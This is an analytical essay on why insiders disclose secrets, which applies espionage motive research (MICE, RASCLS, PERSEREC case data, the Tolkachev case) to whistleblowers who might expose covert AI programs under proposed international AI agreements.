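# Why insiders betray secrets: espionage and insider-threat research applied to covert AI programs

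## Who could expose a covert AI program

An insider is a person whose job gives authorized access to an organization's secrets, sites or systems. Most insiders keep those secrets, but a few pass them to a foreign government, a newspaper or an inspector. Counterintelligence researchers, who study how to stop foreign spying, have asked why for decades. Their best-known answer is MICE, a list of motives for spying: money, ideology, compromise and ego. Later researchers collected datasets of spy cases, described how intelligence officers recruit people, and modelled the steps by which a motive turns into an act.

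The same question now matters to people who design international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them want states to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems, and assume that a state might sign such an agreement and then cheat. A covert AI program is AI development that a state hides because an agreement it has joined forbids or limits it. Several proposals for catching such a program rely on its own staff to reveal it to a verifier, the treaty body or foreign state that checks compliance. No agreement of this kind is in force, so nobody has observed how the staff of a covert AI program behave. Almost all the evidence about insiders' motives comes from other settings.

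### Why outsiders may miss it

A draft treaty gives an idea of what a state would have to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop progress toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-center chip, outside monitored sites; that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods.

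Chips and data centers leave traces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways a foreign state could look for them without permission, such as satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs records and large payments, and gives a way to evade each. A cheating state could bury the data center and pump its heat into a large body of water, place it inside a power plant, buy through shell companies, or use older or domestically made chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers secret data centers so hard to find that it favors tracking chips from the factory onward. Tracking would constrain a cheating state because very few companies can make advanced chips, but it does less about chips the state owned before the agreement began.

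Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is about one server's worth. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. This helps a cheat only to a degree, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips, which makes detection likelier. But a state with a secret data center could do that testing too, and Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge for verification.

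A state can open a known laboratory to inspectors and show what the team there is doing, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof and conclude that states cannot reliably verify rules on AI through unilateral means alone, such as satellites and intelligence operations. However, the members of a hidden team know that it exists and could expose it.

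### What the proposals ask of insiders, and why insiders would agree

The simplest assumption is that some insiders already want to talk and need only safety and perhaps a reward. Wasil and colleagues stated this assumption early on, listing whistleblowers among the verification methods that don't require the suspected state's consent. They suggested that governments offer legal protection, anonymous channels, help with jobs and legal costs, and money for information that checks out. They warned that a determined state could physically or digitally stop its employees from reaching the verifier, and that it could keep the organization small and secretive. They suggested regular in-person interviews to counter the first problem.

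Scher and Thiergart made similar requests, including guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that could withstand intense state surveillance. They rated both whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year, while most of the other methods in their survey need years of research first. The rating reflects how quickly states could set up a program, not whether anyone inside a covert project would use it. On the second question, Scher and Thiergart offer precedent and an expectation that such programs are "likely to be effective".

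The most detailed plan is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which proposes six layers of verification. Three depend on technical devices. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work, which depend on people. Baker and colleagues include these because large groups find it hard to collude without someone disclosing something. Interviews can work even if an insider has no motive to disclose anything, because the person may lie badly. Whistleblowing needs a motive, which Baker and colleagues would try to strengthen through training, hiring practices, a workplace culture that values safety, public statements by leaders, financial rewards and asylum.

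They also found a way to ask less of insiders. Employees could privately read the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work and say whether they are true. An engineer who knows nothing of a secret project might still notice that the official record misdescribes a training run she worked on. Saying so takes less courage than smuggling out documents. But the method reaches only people whom the state has declared or the verifier has found by other means.

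Baker and colleagues doubt that all this would be enough. A state could divide the work so that each person knows only a fragment (compartmentalization), and fill the sensitive posts with a small group of loyal people whom it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. They accept that every accomplice might then lie successfully, and say it is unclear whether incentives would overcome a major effort of this kind. The effectiveness of whistleblowing, they write, depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices", and the cheating state has a good deal of control over both.

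In the notes to Article X of their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that people working on a secret violation may themselves fear superintelligent AI. On this view, insiders already have a reason to speak, and the treaty should make speaking safer. Article X therefore covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk. It voids any non-disclosure agreement that would block a report, makes retaliation a violation of the treaty, and obliges member states to offer asylum and safe passage. It does not provide for payment. Scher and colleagues considered including payment and warned that others might see it as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries", although their notes on an earlier article mention financial incentives as something states could offer.

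Fear of the technology could plausibly motivate some AI researchers to expose a covert program. But a government that starts a forbidden program presumably thinks the danger is tolerable, or that losing a race would be worse, and it can choose staff who agree. Some would still change their minds as the work advanced, and exposure out of fear would depend on them.

Scher's later paper relies on whistleblowers most heavily. It catalogs 28 mechanisms, eight of them aimed at covert projects, and ranks whistleblowers first among those eight in an informal comparison of costs and benefits. Scher expects whistleblowers, together with intelligence gathering, to be the most effective way of finding such projects. Besides rewards and asylum, he suggests that leaders appeal to duty by declaring publicly that taking part in forbidden research is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders. He cites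 as precedent a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. However, a leader hiding a program could issue the same declaration and tell the program's staff to ignore it.

Scher also guesses that criminalizing such research would cut the total effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If that is right, disclosure could become less likely, because the people still working would be those whom neither the law nor social stigma had deterred, or those whose own government had assured them that the law did not apply.

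Harack and colleagues put less weight on people. The more inspectors learn from a state's staff, the more of its legitimate secrets they expose, and Harack and colleagues judge this problem much more severe for checks on personnel than for checks on hardware. They would verify AI rules mainly through chips and add personnel checks where the information is not too sensitive. Careful accounting for chips leaves less room for a secret program, because chips that inspectors can account for are not available for cheating. But it cannot show what happens on chips that inspectors have never found.

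### The kinds of insider

Baker and colleagues list who would know about three types of violation: false declarations about permitted work, secret use of a known computing cluster, and a hidden data center. The table below rearranges their list by occupation. The middle column is an inference from what each job involves.

| Insider | What the job would plausibly reveal | Violation, following Baker and colleagues |
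|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | What the model is, how the team trained it, whether the official record is true | All three |
| Officials and executives who order or coordinate the work | The decision to cheat and its purpose | All three |
| Specialists who falsify evidence or defeat monitoring devices | How the deception works | All three |
| Staff who manage or oversee a cluster | Chip use that no declared project explains | Secret use of a known cluster |
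| Staff who design and set up a cluster | The number and type of chips | Hidden data center |
| Construction, maintenance and security workers | The location and size of the site | Hidden data center |
| Suppliers of chips, power and equipment | Unusual orders and where they went | Hidden data center |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Payments, contracts and front companies | Hidden data center |

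A hidden data center involves the widest range of people, which is somewhat reassuring for verifiers because it is also what Scher worries about most. A small research project on a single server needs only a few researchers and perhaps one official to approve the money, so it has few possible informants, all of them closely involved in the secret work.

These people differ first in what they understand. An electrician may know that a warehouse has far too much cooling but not that a treaty forbids it. He won't know he has a secret to betray until somebody tells him what to look for. Wasil and colleagues would also listen to local residents, who are in the same position but are not insiders. Officials, by contrast, can prove intent, but they would also bear the most blame if the program were exposed.

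The specialists who falsify evidence are unusual because outsiders might be able to list them. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and said that the few groups that are very good at attacking hardware know one another. A verifier could try to identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to report. Changes to a chip's design would also be hard to keep secret. Another interviewee, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that such changes normally pass through several layers of approval and become known to many people in the company.

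People who could expose a covert program probably differ in pay and belief as much as in knowledge, though the proposals contain little information about either. A leading AI researcher has rare skills, can probably earn a good living elsewhere, and may have firm views on whether advanced AI is dangerous. A security guard may have no view on this, and a reward could be worth many years' wages to him. A procurement officer might care mainly about avoiding prison for forged invoices. A motive that would persuade one of the three might have no effect on the other two.

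The mix of people may also change. AI systems are doing more of the work of AI research, and Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement exists. The researchers, who understand the most about a covert program, would then be the first group to shrink. Even if AI engineers become fully automatable, Baker and colleagues expect leaders, the workers who build and maintain data centers, and the people who oversee the AI systems in use to remain.

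### Spying, leaking and reporting to a verifier

An insider in any of these jobs could disclose the program in different ways. Disclosure here means deliberately passing information about the program to any outsider who could act on it. Espionage is secretly passing protected information to a foreign power or cause, usually to give it an advantage. A leak goes to the press, an advocacy group or the public to gain publicity. A report to a verifier goes to the body or state that checks the agreement, to show that someone has broken the rules.

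One government may treat a disclosure as whistleblowing while another treats it as espionage. Article X of the draft treaty protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information to the coalition or any member state. It would protect a Chinese engineer who told American officials about a secret data center, or an American who told Chinese officials, though the engineer's own government would very likely call it spying. Baker and colleagues try to separate reporting from espionage by having both sides agree on the reporting program in advance. Employees could describe a violation in general terms and point to what the verifier should investigate, but could not hand over models, data or code outside secure arrangements. They argue that states might accept this as legitimate and even let employees speak privately with the verifier.

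Someone who would never sell secrets to a rival might be willing to reveal that their government has broken its own promise, especially if that government once signed a document telling people to report violations. This is only a conjecture, but it is the main reason to be careful about applying findings on spies to people who might expose a covert AI program. Most research on motive concerns people who gave secrets to a foreign power, and a person who goes to a verifier may have quite different reasons.

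In a fully hidden program, the distinction between reporting to a verifier and spying could be small in practice. Baker and colleagues note that important features of a formal scheme, such as regular interviews, need the cooperation of the inspected state. A state that conceals a whole team will not send its members to be interviewed. A member who wanted to report the program would have to find the verifier alone, keep the contact secret from colleagues and the security service, and accept that the promised protection might not arrive in time. Apart from the purpose, this is close to walking into a foreign embassy and offering to spy.

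So the proposals depend on what would motivate a researcher, an official or an electrician inside a covert AI program to expose it, and no device can determine that. They list money, safety for the family, fear of the technology and a sense of duty as possible motives. The longest record of what has motivated insiders in the past comes from counterintelligence services, which compiled it while trying to stop them.

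## MICE and later classifications of motive

MICE began as a rule of thumb, and nobody is sure who invented it. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace its first appearance in print to the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States in 1979, though they suspect the idea was already common. Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, follows the writer Leo Carl, who called it a KGB acronym. According to Smith's article on why ordinary people become spies, Levchenko himself described it as American. ChinaFile credits the FBI, and ASIS International's *All About MICE* credits the CIA. Recruiters use the list to work out how to persuade a target, and security officers use it to explain betrayals afterward.

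### The four letters

As a motive, money covers greed and debt, but also needs such as a relative's medical bills or a child's schooling. Someone who spies only for money should respond to how much he is offered, and whoever pays him should be able to control him. Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Ankara during the Second World War, sold documents to Germany under the code name Cicero. Petkus recounts that Bazna's German handler (the intelligence officer who manages a spy) deliberately counted out the banknotes slowly in front of him, and felt that the money gave him a certain power over Bazna. Money can also matter for what it represents. Charney and Irvin cite the CIA psychologist Terry Thompson, who lists the prestige that comes with wealth and the flattery of being worth paying.

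Ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. A spy who believes in the cause can be expected to work for years for little or no money. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no salary from Cuba. Charney and Irvin caution that a spy can also adopt a belief to excuse what he was going to do anyway.

Compromise, or coercion, means a foreign service has leverage over the person, often evidence of an affair or a crime. Such a spy mainly wants to escape punishment, so he will probably do the minimum and break free when he can. CIA training discourages the method for this reason.

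Ego is the most loosely defined of the four MICE motives. Charney and Irvin think that Levchenko meant a desire for challenge, adventure and excitement. Later users extended it to officers who want revenge for being passed over and employees who think they are cleverer than their bosses. Charney and Irvin suggest that every MICE motive except coercion could come under ego, because money and ideology both serve a person's self-image. If so, ego does little to distinguish one spy from another.

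### Whether to offer money

American recruiters didn't always start with money. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime forerunner, taught its officers a list of steps for recruiting agents, the people who spy for a service. The last step, in capitals, was "Do not try to buy people". Officers were first to learn a person's interests, weaknesses, religion and politics, and then choose an appeal to suit him, such as a religious one for a priest. When they approached him, they were to let him make the first concrete suggestions and leave themselves a way out if he refused. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), a history and critique in the CIA's journal, reprints the list.

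Burkett attributes the change to circumstances. The OSS mostly worked in occupied countries, where people had patriotic reasons to help and, as the war turned against Germany, felt growing pressure to show that they had resisted. In the Cold War the CIA needed officials with access to the secrets of communist governments, and the wartime warning lost much of its force. Burkett writes that the average CIA officer today, if asked why people spy, would recite MICE and think of money first. As evidence, he cites the many Americans caught spying who named money as their only or main motive. But this evidence is about people who betrayed the United States, while the CIA's officers were trying to recruit foreigners.

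Money may also appear in so many cases because handlers introduce it. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, write that intelligence officers learn to bring money into a relationship as quickly as possible, because a payment and a signed receipt look like a contract. They consider relationships based on belief or revenge less stable and harder to control. But Christopher Felix, a former operations officer whom Burkett quotes, had seen that when American officers cut off an agent's funds to enforce discipline, they turned him into a mere pensioner and often got unreliable information.

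Designers of AI agreements must also decide whether to pay whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues left payment out of the whistleblower article of their draft treaty. Their position is close to that of the OSS, although they were worried about how payment would look to other states. Whether they chose well depends partly on whether a reward would attract people or put off those who want to act on principle, and we can't determine that from any of these classifications.

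### Rival lists

Taylor and Snow gathered public information on 139 Americans officially charged with spying during or shortly after the Cold War, and sorted nearly all the motives into money, ideology, ingratiation and disgruntlement. They define ingratiation as betraying secrets to meet an obligation of friendship or love, or to impress someone whose approval the spy wants. Disgruntlement is the feeling of being overlooked, overworked and under-appreciated. They have no category for coercion because they found only four cases of blackmail. They list self-importance, family ties and a fascination with spying under "other factors".

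Two of Taylor and Snow's cases show how much the recorded motive depends on the coder. William Kampiles, a young CIA employee, failed to become a case officer, who recruits and runs agents. He stole a classified document and sold it to the Soviet embassy in Greece. He apparently hoped to be hired by the KGB and then return to the CIA as a double agent. Taylor and Snow treat this as fantasy, but a coder with less information might have seen only a sale and written "money". Daniel Richardson, a US Army tank instructor, offered to sell defense information to the Soviet embassy soon after the army demoted him to managing a tool room. Taylor and Snow use him to illustrate disgruntlement. They also had a rule that people who sold secrets because they resented low pay counted as disgruntled rather than greedy.

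MICE has many variations. One adds a G for grievance, treating resentment as a separate motive from ego.

The US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which keeps the main database of American espionage cases, listed six motives in its first report, in 1992: money, ideology, coercion, disgruntlement or revenge, ingratiation, and thrills or self-importance. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a later PERSEREC report, lists seven. It separates thrills from self-importance, which Herbig prefers to call recognition. She means a desire for reward or respect for one's talents, such as a promotion or the private satisfaction of advising someone powerful. The report also makes ideology part of divided loyalties, a commitment to another country or cause that an American puts before the United States. This category covers both a communist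 and a person who simply wants to help the country where his parents were born.

The table shows roughly how the lists correspond.

| What moves the person | MICE | Taylor and Snow | PERSEREC, following Herbig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need or greed | Money | Money, unless the person resents low pay | Money |
| Belief in a cause | Ideology | Ideology | Divided loyalties |
| Attachment to another country | Ideology, loosely | Ideology | Divided loyalties |
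| Threats or blackmail | Compromise or coercion | No category | Coercion |
| Wish to please or help someone | No category; ego at a stretch | Ingratiation | Ingratiation |
| Resentment | Ego, or grievance if there is a G | Disgruntlement | Disgruntlement |
| Excitement | Ego | Other factors | Thrills |
| Wish for status or respect | Ego | Other factors | Recognition or ego |

Herbig's coders can also give one person several motives, ranked as primary, secondary and tertiary. She calls a person's only or primary motive a strong motive. She admits that the ranking is subjective, because the coders rely on published sources rather than interviews. They prefer evidence from the time of the crime to what a spy says after capture, when people tend to describe themselves generously, but for some spies only the later explanations are available.

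Some people who might expose a covert AI program don't fit any of these lists well. Suppose an engineer reports a secret training run because she thinks her government should keep the treaty it signed. A researcher classifying her motive would probably choose ideology or divided loyalties, but she may feel that she is loyal to her country and that the officials running the program are not. Asylum is also hard to classify. Burkett counts a ticket out of an undesirable environment among the things money can provide, but an offer of safety may only remove a reason for silence without giving anyone a reason to speak.

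### RASCLS

MICE classifies the reasons a person already has. Burkett thinks it has outlived its usefulness, partly because officers who look for debts and vices come to see their agents as flawed people who need controlling. He would rather they understood how a relationship produces consent. He draws on the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose 1984 book *Influence* describes six principles that salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters use to get others to comply. Burkett's colleague Steve Kleinman turned the principles' initials into RASCLS: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. Cialdini argues that people rely on mental shortcuts because nobody has time to weigh every decision, and that a skilled persuader can trigger these shortcuts without seeming to.

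Reciprocation is the urge to return a favor. CIA instructors tell officers always to bring an agent something to eat or drink. An officer may also help a potential agent with a visa or advise him on a small problem, which gives the officer a reason to see him again and ask for something. A concession can work like a gift. A Boy Scout once offered Cialdini a five-dollar circus ticket and then, before he had answered, a one-dollar chocolate bar. Cialdini bought two bars, although he doesn't like chocolate. In his later experiments, people who first heard a less attractive request agreed to a milder one more often than people who heard only the mild one, and having agreed, they were more open to further requests. Burkett suggests that officers use the technique to make an agent's first tasks seem light.

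Authority is the tendency to go along with people who appear to have power or knowledge. The OSS told its officers to give the impression of a powerful and well-organized body. Burkett writes that a case officer's strongest claim to authority is that he knows more than the agent about the dangers of the operation. Burkett also thinks threats to withhold money are a sign that the officer has failed to gain real influence.

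Cialdini's scarcity principle is that people want a thing more when it is rare or about to disappear. A recruiter can present spying as a brief chance to act on beliefs that the person has already voiced. Burkett thinks this helps with the free-rider problem, in which even someone who wants a regime to fall would find it safer to let other people take the risks.

Commitment and consistency refer to people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done. Burkett gives the example of Chinese interrogators in the Korean War, who led some American prisoners to confess falsely to war crimes. They began by getting a prisoner to admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then had him write this down, expand on it and defend it. A recruiter can use the same approach by first asking for something harmless, such as an office telephone directory.

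The principle of liking is that people are more willing to help someone who resembles them, flatters them or seems to understand them. Burkett wants the officer to become perhaps the only person who truly understands the agent. Social proof is the habit of looking at what others do, especially in unfamiliar situations. An officer can't show an agent other spies, but can mention that earlier partners got documents out in a certain way, or name people whose spying helped free their countries.

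Burkett calls RASCLS more effective than MICE and says it rests on decades of experiments in social psychology. But he reports no test on agents, only examples. One is Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who began selling secrets to the CIA in Vienna in 1953 to support a wife and a mistress. Burkett points out that Popov's handler also reminded Popov of an older brother, helped him look competent at work and encouraged his anger at the state's treatment of peasants. The other is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985, intending to sell information once for $50,000. The KGB's Victor Cherkashin told Ames that keeping him safe was all that mattered, and asked which Soviets working for the CIA might be able to expose him. Ames wrote down the names of almost every agent the CIA had in the Soviet Union.

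These stories are plausible, but Burkett chose them knowing how they ended. He gives no cases in which an officer used the same methods and the person refused, so we can't tell how much the methods helped. Herbig, who discusses his article, cautions that a favor may automatically produce some favor in return, but not espionage. Spies risk far more than the dollar someone spends on a chocolate bar. Popov was executed with a bullet to the back of the head. Ames had also decided to sell secrets before he met Cherkashin, so RASCLS can at most explain why he went so much further than he had planned.

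The staff of a covert AI program would probably have to find the verifier on their own before a patient and reassuring contact could make the difference between one vague tip and continued help.

### One spy under every scheme

Adolf Tolkachev is a good test case because he wrote down his reasons for spying. He was a senior engineer at a Moscow radar institute, and from 1979 to 1985 he gave the CIA a very large number of documents on Soviet aircraft and missiles. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) tells the story from the CIA's own files.

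In January 1977 Tolkachev went up to a driver at a Moscow gas station, asked in English whether he was American, and left a note on the car seat. The driver happened to be the head of the CIA's Moscow office. Headquarters feared that Tolkachev was a dangle, a false volunteer controlled by the KGB, and forbade any reply. He tried twice more in February and again in May, when he banged on the car. In December he gave a letter with two pages about aircraft electronics to a man with an American-plated car who was shopping at a market. The following February he handed over another note with all but two digits of his telephone number, and later stood at a bus stop holding the missing digits on two pieces of plywood. On March 1, 1978, in his seventh approach in fourteen months, he delivered eleven more pages and his full name, and said he would give up if nobody answered. The CIA telephoned four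 days later and first met him on New Year's Day 1979.

At that meeting he called himself "a dissident at heart". In a note that April he wrote that the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, both critics of the Soviet state, had influenced him significantly. He had considered mailing leaflets but decided it was useless, and his top secret clearance made it unsafe to contact dissidents. He told at least one CIA officer that the fate of his wife's parents was a key reason. The authorities had executed her mother in 1938 and kept her father in a labor camp for years.

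In the same note, Tolkachev asked to be paid in stages over twelve years, and complained that the CIA had not rewarded him properly for his lonely efforts to break down its distrust. He mentioned a six-figure sum like the one paid to Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot who had flown his MiG-25 to Japan in 1976. When the CIA approved rubles worth almost $100,000, he replied that by six figures he had meant "six zeroes". In December 1979 he took this back, saying that he had only wanted proper recognition, didn't really need the money, and would put it away. By May 1980 the two sides had settled on a yearly salary equal to the American president's, with more in later years. Most of it went into an account that he could use if he ever left the Soviet Union. He later persuaded the CIA to convert his interest into rubles at the black-market rate, which gave him more than four times as much. He also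 wanted to give some of his pay to the families of persecuted dissidents, but this was never arranged.

Tolkachev could fit three of the four MICE categories. His politics point to ideology and his bargaining to money, but he also wrote that payment was, "to an even greater extent", a measure of the importance of his work, which sounds like ego. Royden similarly concludes that Tolkachev wanted a salary mainly as proof that the CIA valued him. Nobody seems to have coerced him.

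Taylor and Snow's list has no main category for ego, so a coder would have to classify Tolkachev under ideology or money. Disgruntlement would be a poor fit, because his anger was about his wife's family and the Soviet system, and Royden reports no quarrel at work. In the version of MICE that adds a G for grievance, the same anger could easily count. PERSEREC's database covers only Americans, but its categories would allow a fuller answer, probably with divided loyalties first, recognition second and money third. Ingratiation would not fit. Tolkachev asked the CIA for rock music, a Walkman, drawing pens and architecture books for his teenage son, and Royden puts the son's needs high among his reasons for continuing, but Tolkachev can't have been spying to win his son's approval because the son knew nothing about it.

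RASCLS explains little about the first fourteen months, when the CIA tried to ignore Tolkachev. The principles stretch easily enough that even this could be called scarcity. They are more useful for the years that followed. The CIA's gifts and medicines look like reciprocation, and Tolkachev's remark that he had chosen a course with no way back looks like consistency. Liking seems a weaker fit, because when his first handler left Moscow in 1980, he accepted the replacement without hesitation, though the CIA had worried about how he would react.

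The coding also depends on which of Tolkachev's statements one believes. All of them date from the period of the spying, as Herbig prefers, but he made them to a buyer he was negotiating with. A claim to be a dissident could reassure an agency that suspected a trap, and a lack of interest in luxuries could reassure officers who feared he would spend too freely. He wrote in 1979 that he had never wanted a car and that neither he nor his wife wanted the burden of a dacha, a country house. By October 1980 he had bought a car, and it later emerged that he had bought a dacha too. Royden admits that he apparently did want to enjoy some of the money. Even Tolkachev's early wish to do "what Belenko did" is ambiguous, because Taylor and Snow describe Belenko as a man keen to escape his family life and get rich.

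His conduct is better evidence of his motive than his letters. He kept approaching Americans for over a year without payment, at the risk of his life. In 1983 he expected arrest so strongly that he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in. He burned his spying equipment, but a year later he was asking for new cameras. By then he had more than a million dollars waiting in the West, but he refused to discuss escape because his wife and son would not leave. This is hard to explain by money alone, and probably reflects both belief and pride in his work. The KGB arrested him in 1985, after at least one former CIA officer had betrayed him, and the Soviet authorities executed him the next year.

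### Describing and predicting

Lists of motives are useful for describing spies after the fact. Researchers can use them to compare hundreds of cases and see whether some motives are becoming more common, if the coders apply the same rules throughout. The lists can also help a verifier decide what to offer insiders, which could include respect and a sense of purpose as well as money.

These classifications are much worse at identifying who will act. Charney and Irvin find MICE too general for this and warn that users may oversimplify a case to fit one letter, for instance by deciding that Ames was simply greedy. More detailed lists still describe only people who did betray secrets. Debts, resentments and strong opinions are common, but Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. To learn how much a motive raises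 the odds, researchers would also need to study people who had the same motive and did not betray secrets.

Tolkachev's case also shows how hard it is to identify a spy using MICE. A Soviet security officer who checked him against it in 1976 would have seen an engineer with a long marriage, a comfortable apartment and, counting his secrecy bonus, nearly three times the average salary. The one obvious warning sign was what had happened to his wife's parents, but many loyal Soviet citizens had relatives with similar histories.

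## What case datasets show about why people spy

A single case such as Tolkachev's can support several explanations and can't show which motives are common. PERSEREC tries to find out which are common by counting them across cases. The US Defense Department set up the center in 1986, a year after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years and built a ring of accomplices.

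PERSEREC has published four reports from its database. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff 1992) covered 117 people, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff 2002) covered 150, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) covered 173, and Herbig's 2017 report covered 209. The 2017 report has the fullest figures. The 2008 report is useful mainly for checking how the figures changed as more cases came to light.

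### What goes into the database

The coders take most of their facts from newspapers, magazines and biographies, and have searched several agencies' classified files for missing ones. Several people have done the coding over the years, using a detailed codebook.

Most of the Americans in the database were convicted of espionage, attempted espionage or conspiracy. It also includes people who defected or died before trial, people who got immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power, if there is evidence that they collected information for it. "Spy" is a loose term for this group, since 54 of the 209 were stopped before they passed anything to anyone.

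Some of the 209 were not insiders either. Among people who began to spy in 1990 or later, 44 percent had no current security clearance. In 2008, Herbig examined how 44 people without a clearance had spied. Eighteen relied on an accomplice who had access, ten passed information that was sensitive but unclassified, seven used what they remembered from an earlier job, and six stole classified material. The motive tables count these people together with cleared staff, so the tables are only a rough guide to insiders' motives.

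Herbig groups people by the year they began to spy rather than the year of arrest, to compare the circumstances in which they made the choice. Her three groups are 68 people who began between 1947 and 1979, 74 who began in the 1980s, and 67 who began between 1990 and 2015.

The coders then decide on motives. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who had come from Taiwan, sent information to a Chinese official and paid two Defense Department employees to supply it. Herbig ranks Kuo's motives as money, then loyalty to China, then the thrill of a complicated double life. One of his sources, the weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, believed the information was going to Taiwan. Kuo paid for Bergersen's gambling in Las Vegas and talked of making him a partner in a defense consulting firm. Herbig lists money first for Bergersen too, followed by a wish to please a generous friend and hope of a better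 career, although Bergersen denied in court that he did it for money and blamed his addictions. The other source, James Fondren, wrote papers for $800 to $1,500 each, and Herbig lists his motive as money, perhaps mixed with a desire for recognition.

As with Taylor and Snow's cases, another coder could have ranked Bergersen's motives differently. Putting friendship or career first would lower the count for money by one.

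### Money, ideology and divided loyalties

The table below gives each person's strong motive, meaning their only or top-ranked motive. The percentages are Herbig's, and a few are a point lower than the counts imply because she adds figures she has already rounded.

| Strong motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
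| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

Ideology faded sharply as a motive for American spies after the 1940s, before most of the people in the dataset began spying. Among those who began between 1947 and 1979, money was already twice as common a motive as divided loyalties, a category that includes ideology. Money peaked in the 1980s. Since 1990 it has led divided loyalties by only one person, so a coder could have reversed their order by classifying one person differently. The common summary of this history as a move from ideology to money is therefore at best half right.

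Devotion to communism, which many people mean by ideology in this context, was never common in the database. Herbig found it in 14 percent of those who began spying before 1980 and 4 percent of those who began in the 1980s. The figure returned to 14 percent after 1990, but that was only five people, who spied for Cuba or North Korea.

The peak in money as a motive during the 1980s had a lot to do with who was trying to spy. More than half of the people who began in that decade were under 30, compared with 38 percent of those who began earlier and 16 percent of those who began later. Herbig describes many of them as young enlisted servicemen who hoped to make some money and usually failed. The authorities stopped 39 percent of the 1980s group before they had passed anything, against 9 percent of those who began before 1980. Commentators at the time worried that American values were declining.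 The peak may also reflect a large number of amateurs who tried to sell secrets and were easy to catch. Volunteers most often contacted a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watched the embassies most likely to be interested.

Coercion disappeared as a strong motive after 1980. Herbig explains that foreign services had mainly coerced people by threatening their relatives behind the Iron Curtain or threatening to expose them as homosexual, and that both threats had lost most of their force by the 1990s.

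### Counting people instead of motives

Herbig also counts every motive that the coders recorded, including those they ranked second or third. More than half of the people who began spying since 1990 wanted money, although her summary gives money as a motive for 28 percent of them, down from 41 percent before 1980 and 45 percent in the 1980s.

The 28 percent is money's share of all recorded motives. The 67 people who began spying since 1990 had 134 recorded motives between them, and 37 of those were money. No one has the same motive recorded twice, so money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people, or 55 percent.

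To see why the two figures differ, suppose ten people all spy for money and five of them are also angry with their boss. Money motivates 100 percent of the people but makes up only ten of the fifteen motives, or 67 percent. The more motives the coders find per person, the smaller each motive's share becomes, even if just as many people have it.

The next table recalculates Herbig's counts by person. Each column adds up to more than 100 percent because many people had several motives.

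| Any motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Herbig's share of motives, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 of 68 (60%) | 58 of 74 (78%) | 37 of 67 (55%) | 28% |
| Divided loyalties | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) | 22% |
| Ingratiation | 6 (9%) | 12 (16%) | 22 (33%) | 16% |
| Disgruntlement | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) | 15% |
| Recognition | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) | 13% |
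| Thrills | 10 (15%) | 10 (14%) | 5 (7%) | 4% |
| Coercion | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) | 2% |

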